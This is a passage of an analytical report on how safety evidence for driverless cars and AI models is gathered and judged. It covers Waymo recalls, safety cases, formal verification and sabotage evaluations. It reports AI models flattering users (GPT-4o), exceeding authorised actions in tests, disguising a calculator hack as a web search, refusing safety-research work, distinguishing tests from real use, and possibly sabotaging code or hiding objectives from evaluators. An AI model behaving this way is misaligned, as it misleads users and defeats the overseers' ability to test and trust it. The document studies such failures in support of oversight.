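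The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, which makes it the right comparison for judging how Waymo changes current traffic. It cannot show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims provide partial evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that Swiss Re, an insurance company, conducted with Waymo. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

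Waymo's own researchers did the main analysis. They published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two outside analyses, by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the claim of greater safety. At 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, and the figure has hardly changed while the distance has grown almost fortyfold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* itself compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data from any company. Its findings also support the claim of greater safety, but a mix of crash types cannot show how often crashes happen.

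Raw accident counts can mislead because they don't account for miles driven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

Waymo concedes that nobody can yet tell whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would have led to about three deaths. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. Waymo points instead to encouraging but simulated evidence, in which its software replaced one of the drivers in fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash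 when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

Interpreting even a single real crash may require a simulation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that in its model a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The comparison puts the human driver in "this same situation", but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly because other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools, including their speed.

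### School buses

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. Averaging can therefore hide a fault in one new release, and the comparison excludes faults that cause no crash; both problems occurred in the autumn of 2025.

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while children were still getting on or off. In an Atlanta incident that NHTSA investigated, the car steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and then drove along the whole left side of the bus.

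Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road. The fault came from the interaction of two parts that each worked roughly as intended.

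Waymo states that it evaluates every candidate release against set criteria, but the recall report does not describe what school-bus tests the August release had passed. The tests probably did not include a long enough wait beside a bus, in a position where the new prediction method would go wrong. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the whole fleet was updated between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

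The violations continued after the software update. Austin's school district told CBS News that one citation came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*), and by late January the district had documented 23 incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

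At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and has not yet determined the probable cause. A test of the driving software alone could not have revealed this failure, because the software stopped the car and sent a sensible question. The test would have had to include the assistant, with the same view of the scene and the same time to answer as on the job.

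### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected the water and classified it as possibly impassable, but drove in after slowing down. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), any of 3,791 vehicles could do the same on higher-speed roads. Even a test that included this scenario would have recorded a success if it scored only whether the car detected the water.

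Waymo did not have a software repair ready, so on the same day it restricted its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Such restrictions are quick to apply and need no new evidence about the driving software, but they depend on predicting where flooding will occur. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

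Freeways caused more persistent trouble. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in 2025, and its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles. The 271 million miles are therefore no evidence about freeway driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists what went wrong in the spring of 2026:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures.
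- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some had not recognised the construction zone, or had given priority to avoiding other hazards.
- Waymo stopped freeway service again, updated the software from 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

In November, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway service in other states. Waymo filed two more recalls a week later, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo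 was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer.

The Phoenix remedy dealt with planned closures and ramp signs, but the next failure involved cones, which supports Littlewood and Strigini's caution about repairs. The 13 events of the spring fell on only three days, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and tends to make the same mistake at the same closure. The confidence intervals above assume independent events, which is reasonable for ordinary crashes scattered over five areas but not for failures like these.

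### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

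OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It got good results on offline evaluations, which automatically score the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. It also ran safety tests, aimed mainly at serious harm and misuse. It gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version, and they seemed to like the new one. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

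OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The flattery appeared in everyday conversations, so finding it required a measure of flattery rather than unusual test scenarios. OpenAI had no such measure, and the one it did rely on favoured flattering models. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Because people tend to like being agreed with, a trial that measures whether users like a model will favour a flattering one, however many users take part. The testers' impressions were the only evidence without this bias, but OpenAI gave them the least weight.

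OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

### A release that did not happen

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

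This time the tests apparently measured the behaviour that worried the company, and the company acted on the result. The decision was probably easier than the one on GPT-4o, because a model overstepping its instructions in a test is more definite evidence than a tester's feeling that something is off. It is still hard to say how much harm the decision prevented. The model might have overstepped often with users, or the tests might have been harsher than ordinary work, and the forecast can't be checked without a release.

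Several evaluations in 2026 that developers had thought were isolated reached real systems, so the isolation of a test environment needs checking too.

### Why cases are a poor basis for counting

Some failures are more likely to be discovered than others. Austin's school district reported violations filmed by cameras on its buses. A district without cameras might have had as many violations and counted none. NHTSA opened its investigation after an Atlanta television station broadcast a video, and it thought similar earlier incidents were likely given how far Waymo's cars were driving. Waymo must report crashes, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anything. Chatbot failures are easier to discover when users can see them. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in its replies, but few could have noticed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which looked like a web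 search.

Published counts also measure different things. Waymo counted 12 citations that it traced to one software fault. The Austin district alone counted 20 incidents by early December, whatever their cause, and Atlanta's schools counted six. By late January, Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused all nine if any of them happened before it.

Converting a count of failures into a rate requires the number of uses. Waymo's chief safety officer told an Austin television station that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, there were about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks in which the 12 citations fell, or one citation for every 1,200. If it means 9,000, the rate is about one in 5,000. Encounters may also include moving buses, in which case the rate for stopped buses is higher. At one in 1,200, a test of a thousand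 randomly chosen encounters would have had a roughly two in five chance of missing the fault. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the recall report gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the cars were worse than people.

The explanations also warrant some caution, because most of them come from the company whose system failed, and the missing test is easy to name once the failure is known. Recall reports are more reliable than press statements on dates and numbers of vehicles because companies have to file them with a regulator, but the diagnosis is still the manufacturer's.

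Case reports mislead most by omitting how many faults developers found and repaired before release. Suppose one developer's software contains 100 serious faults and its tests catch 95, while another's contains 10 and its tests catch 5. Each ends up with five public failures, although the first has far better tests and the second far better software. An outsider would need the number of repaired faults to tell the two apart. Developers seldom publish it, and the public learned of the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper.

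## Arguments that combine the evidence into a safety claim

Proofs, test counts and simulations each cover only part of what a developer wants to claim before release. A safety case combines them by breaking a claim about the system in use into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. In a common format called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the writer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, and most assumptions enter in that explanation.

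### A safety case for a factory shuttle

Suppose a factory replaces a shuttle with a human driver by a driverless one that travels at up to 15 kilometres per hour. The developer claims that it will hit a person on fewer than one in 10 million trips. An invented safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps in front of the shuttle on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips | 12 cases in 20,000 trips with the old shuttle | People are as careful around a driverless shuttle |
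| Nobody appears less than 5 metres ahead | Fences along the route | The gates stay shut |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people who step out | 30,000 staged crossings without a miss | The staged crossings resemble real ones |
| The shuttle stops for every person it detects | Proof about the braking software | The brakes grip as well as in the model |
| The braking model is accurate in rain | Simulations, compared with 50 real stops | The simulator is equally accurate where there was no real stop |
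| The operator notices if an assumption fails | Monitoring after release | The monitoring works even if the detector does not |

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000 gives the claimed rate. Both figures are upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence, so the developer can have only about 90 per cent confidence in that rate.

The multiplication also assumes that the detector works as well on people who step out in real life as it did in the tests. Suppose all the staged crossings took place in daylight, but half of the real ones happen at dusk, when the detector misses one person in 100. The shuttle will then hit someone about once in 200,000 trips, 50 times as often as claimed, even though the proof about the braking software is still correct. The operator could discover the problem through monitoring, but not from the shuttle's own log alone, because the detector cannot record the people it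 missed.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the whole safety argument mathematical, using three components. A world model describes the effects of any output of the AI system. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Bak and Tran's analysis of the aircraft networks was a small example, with an intruder that flies straight as the world model and a separation of 500 feet as the specification.

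Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model verified against the laws of physics. Verification methods range from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Standard test sets are at level 2, and automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that cause failures, is at level 4. Most testing of language models falls in the lower half of this scale.

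People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier should prove that the specification holds for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do. But if the set includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of a moving car, no car can meet the specification, so someone has to decide which behaviours to leave out.

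One proposal for driverless cars is to have monitors check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions takes over. This depends on the monitors detecting when an assumption fails, and some of the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes had not recognised the construction zone.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

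Andrew Dickson thinks such guarantees are out of reach for the threats that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he points out that a proof applies to symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, perfect software would remove about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

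His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving it never produces anything harmful would require simulating a human body's response to each sequence. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The proof would also need accurate data on the body's initial state. Even with a valid proof, a buyer couldn't be sure that their machine matches the one in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check.

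The DNA argument is strong against a specification such as "never produces anything harmful". It is much weaker against the narrower proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because checking an order against a list does not require simulating a body. But the list will not include new pathogens, so the developer makes the proof feasible by leaving some of the harm out of the specification.

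Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With an ε of one in a million and ten steps a second, this guarantees a 96 per cent probability of safety for an hour, but only 42 per cent for a day. The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm. But a useful guarantee for a day requires a far smaller ε, and the evidence for that value has to come from observing the world, so the limits of statistical testing apply again.

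They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that the kind of model a verifier needs is possible. People might be unable to inspect the AI system's model, and a model accurate enough for an attacker to find one plan that works might not be accurate enough for a verifier to rule out all such plans.

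Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. That is an advantage, as the shuttle example shows, but a developer can write down assumptions without proving anything. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

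In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI systems that are better at mathematics. For driverless cars, he wants formal models of every level of the system and certificates that a machine can check. He concedes that effective techniques exist mainly for the lower levels, such as chips, operating systems and other software. A growing threat is a good reason to fund research on the other levels, but it does not make that research more likely to succeed.

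### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple led an attempt to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in business- and safety-critical domains.

In November 2025, ARIA decided to extend its mathematical tools instead of paying for specialised AI systems that could use them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. ARIA has also cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. According to ARIA, the programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser.

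The change does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible, and ARIA says its conviction is unchanged. But the programme will no longer provide the broad demonstration that could have answered Dickson. Cybersecurity is also well suited to proofs, because much of what a verifier has to model there is software.

### From "no sabotage found" to "does not sabotage"

Nobody has a world model for a general-purpose language model, so safety cases for these systems rely heavily on behavioural tests. One published evaluation shows how much can depend on a single inference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined whether four advanced models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. The researchers built their test on Petri and found no confirmed sabotage.

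A company that wanted to use one of these models would need a stronger claim, that the model will not sabotage its research. To make that claim, the company has to assume that the graders can tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. Sabotage is hard to confirm because a subtle saboteur would write code with plausible bugs. The company also has to assume that the test gave the models enough opportunities for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety research, which reduced the number of trials in which they could have sabotaged it.

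Finally, the models must behave the same way outside the test. UK AISI reports that both Claude models could distinguish tests from real use when asked, so the company cannot assume that they will.

How much the clean result is worth depends on how likely the test was to reveal a saboteur. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, discussed this problem in July 2026 under the name "assessment reliability". Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability π that a model has a hidden fault. The test detects such a fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean test, the probability of a fault is

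π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π].

| Share of faults the test detects | Chance of a fault after a clean test, starting from 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If a developer estimates a 10 per cent chance that a system has a hidden fault, passing a test that detects half of such faults lowers the estimate only to about 5 per cent. Passing a second test with the same detection rate lowers it to 2.7 per cent if the two tests miss faults independently, but not at all if they miss the same ones. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A developer who starts at 50 per cent is still at 9 per cent after the system passes a test that detects 90 per cent of faults.

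False alarms hardly affect the value of a clean result. If a test with 90 per cent detection also flags 10 per cent of good models, a clean result leaves a 1.2 per cent risk that the model is bad, compared with 1.1 per cent if there were no false alarms. False alarms do make an alarm much harder to interpret, because half of the flagged models would be good. A developer who expects many false alarms may then be tempted to explain away a real one.

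### Estimating detection rates with faulty models

Researchers can estimate d by training models to have a known fault, giving them to testers who do not know what the fault is, and counting how often the testers find it. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and complains that laboratories often build them but almost never report how many their tests detect. SoundnessBench uses hidden counterexamples to test verifiers in a similar way.

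*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a blind exercise in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the model's data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, because the teams also differed in their access to data.

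Another cited experiment tested linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. These rates apply to individual replies and to kinds of deception that the researchers had set up, so they do not measure the chance of catching a model with an unknown fault. The probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have.

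Testers need many faulty models to establish a high detection rate. To reduce a 10 per cent risk to 0.1 per cent, a test must miss fewer than 1 per cent of faults. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the test on about 330 faulty models and catch every one to support that claim. The faults in those models would also have to resemble faults that arise by accident, and nobody has a representative sample of those. A fault that researchers trained into a model in a few days may be easier to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training. If the real model can distinguish tests from real use and the deliberately faulty models cannot, the estimated detection rate will be too high.

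Some plans for advanced AI depend on being able to detect misalignment. The key hypothesis of one such plan, called Bumpers and published on Anthropic's alignment blog, is that some known technique could reveal a dangerously misaligned system before it causes unrecoverable harm, though perhaps only after release. Even if the hypothesis is true, the plan could still fail if the developer chooses the wrong technique, applies it too late or doesn't believe the result.

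### What a clean red-team test supports

For harm that shows up in individual replies, Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a developer needs before a test without harmful replies supports a given claim:

| Claim after a clean test | Harm rate p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The result favours a rate of p/2 over p by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
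| The result favours a rate of p/2 over p by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Eight widely used test sets contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most can support the first claim for a harm rate of 1 per cent, but none can support any claim in the table for 0.1 per cent or less. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common kinds of harm and inadequate for rare, catastrophic ones.

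The factor a decision requires depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses seem equally likely before testing, the result has to favour the safer one by a factor of 100. Someone who initially gives the higher rate a 10 per cent chance needs a factor of only about 11, so here too an optimistic starting belief reduces the testing needed.

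The general conclusion is sound, but "favours p/2" is a weak sense of "safe". A harm rate of one in 200 replies would be unacceptable for many uses, yet a test of 520 prompts with no harmful replies cannot rule it out, because the 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate is one in 174.

Kaur also claims that, for common harms, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, a tester expects about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none.

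Kaur considers benchmarks hopeless when fewer than about one reply in 70,000 is harmful, but that limit assumes at most 100,000 prompts. With the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulation, the same formula gives a limit of about one in 940,000, if the conversations are independent and a grader can recognise the harm.

Choosing the right unit to count matters as much as having a large enough sample. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a reply more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, so the share of harmful replies, which is what users experience, could be anywhere between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent. Kaur warns of a similar mistake with human red-teamers, since an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

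### Safety claims in 21 laws and frameworks

Seth and Sankarapu ask whether outside testers can verify what governments want to know. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that testers usually get. They argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or that its bias stays within limits, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none.

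This is true of a model that hides its objective perfectly. For any other model, a clean test lowers the chance of a hidden objective by an amount that depends on the detection rate. Researchers can use faulty models to study how well models can hide their objectives.

The comparison is weaker than its size suggests. Seth and Sankarapu rated three of the 21 instruments red, meaning verification would need access that outside testers do not have. They rated 16 amber and Singapore's AI Verify partly green, and gave a United Nations resolution no rating. One of the three red instruments is a Californian bill that was never enacted, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

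The paper's red rating for SB-53, the Californian law that replaced the vetoed bill, depends heavily on interpretation. As the paper describes it, the law requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The paper infers that the published report is meaningful only if the developer can establish that the model has no hidden objective, and rates the law red because no one can. But the requirement is to publish an assessment, which a developer can do without proving that no hidden objective exists. The paper lists the same kinds of evidence for Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, yet rates it amber. The comparison supports a more modest warning that a developer can comply with such a law without anyone having verified that its model is free of hidden objectives.

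Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which outside testers examine a model's internals in a secure computing environment. The testers would use a linear probe, replace parts of the model's internal activity to see what changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. However, the pilot covers only claims that testers can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses to help make bioweapons". It would therefore not establish whether internal evidence can rule out a hidden objective, which is why Seth and Sankarapu consider such evidence necessary. They admit that the new evidence might be as fragile as the old, in which case they want governments to ask developers for less ambitious claims.

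### What evaluators say about their own work

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of the test. He nevertheless sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests cannot support this kind of claim, that a model lacks a hidden property. Whether the evidence is as strong as Mallen thinks depends on how likely the available methods were to expose such a goal.

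Detection rates depend partly on how much time evaluators have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Finding nothing in four days is weaker evidence than finding nothing in 20, but readers can tell the difference only if the evaluator publishes the testing conditions, as SecureBio did.

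The developer also chooses which evaluators get access. Anthropic has given evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its employees, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to sell its AI tools to businesses. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that such ties can be entirely avoided, because people with the necessary expertise have probably worked together before.
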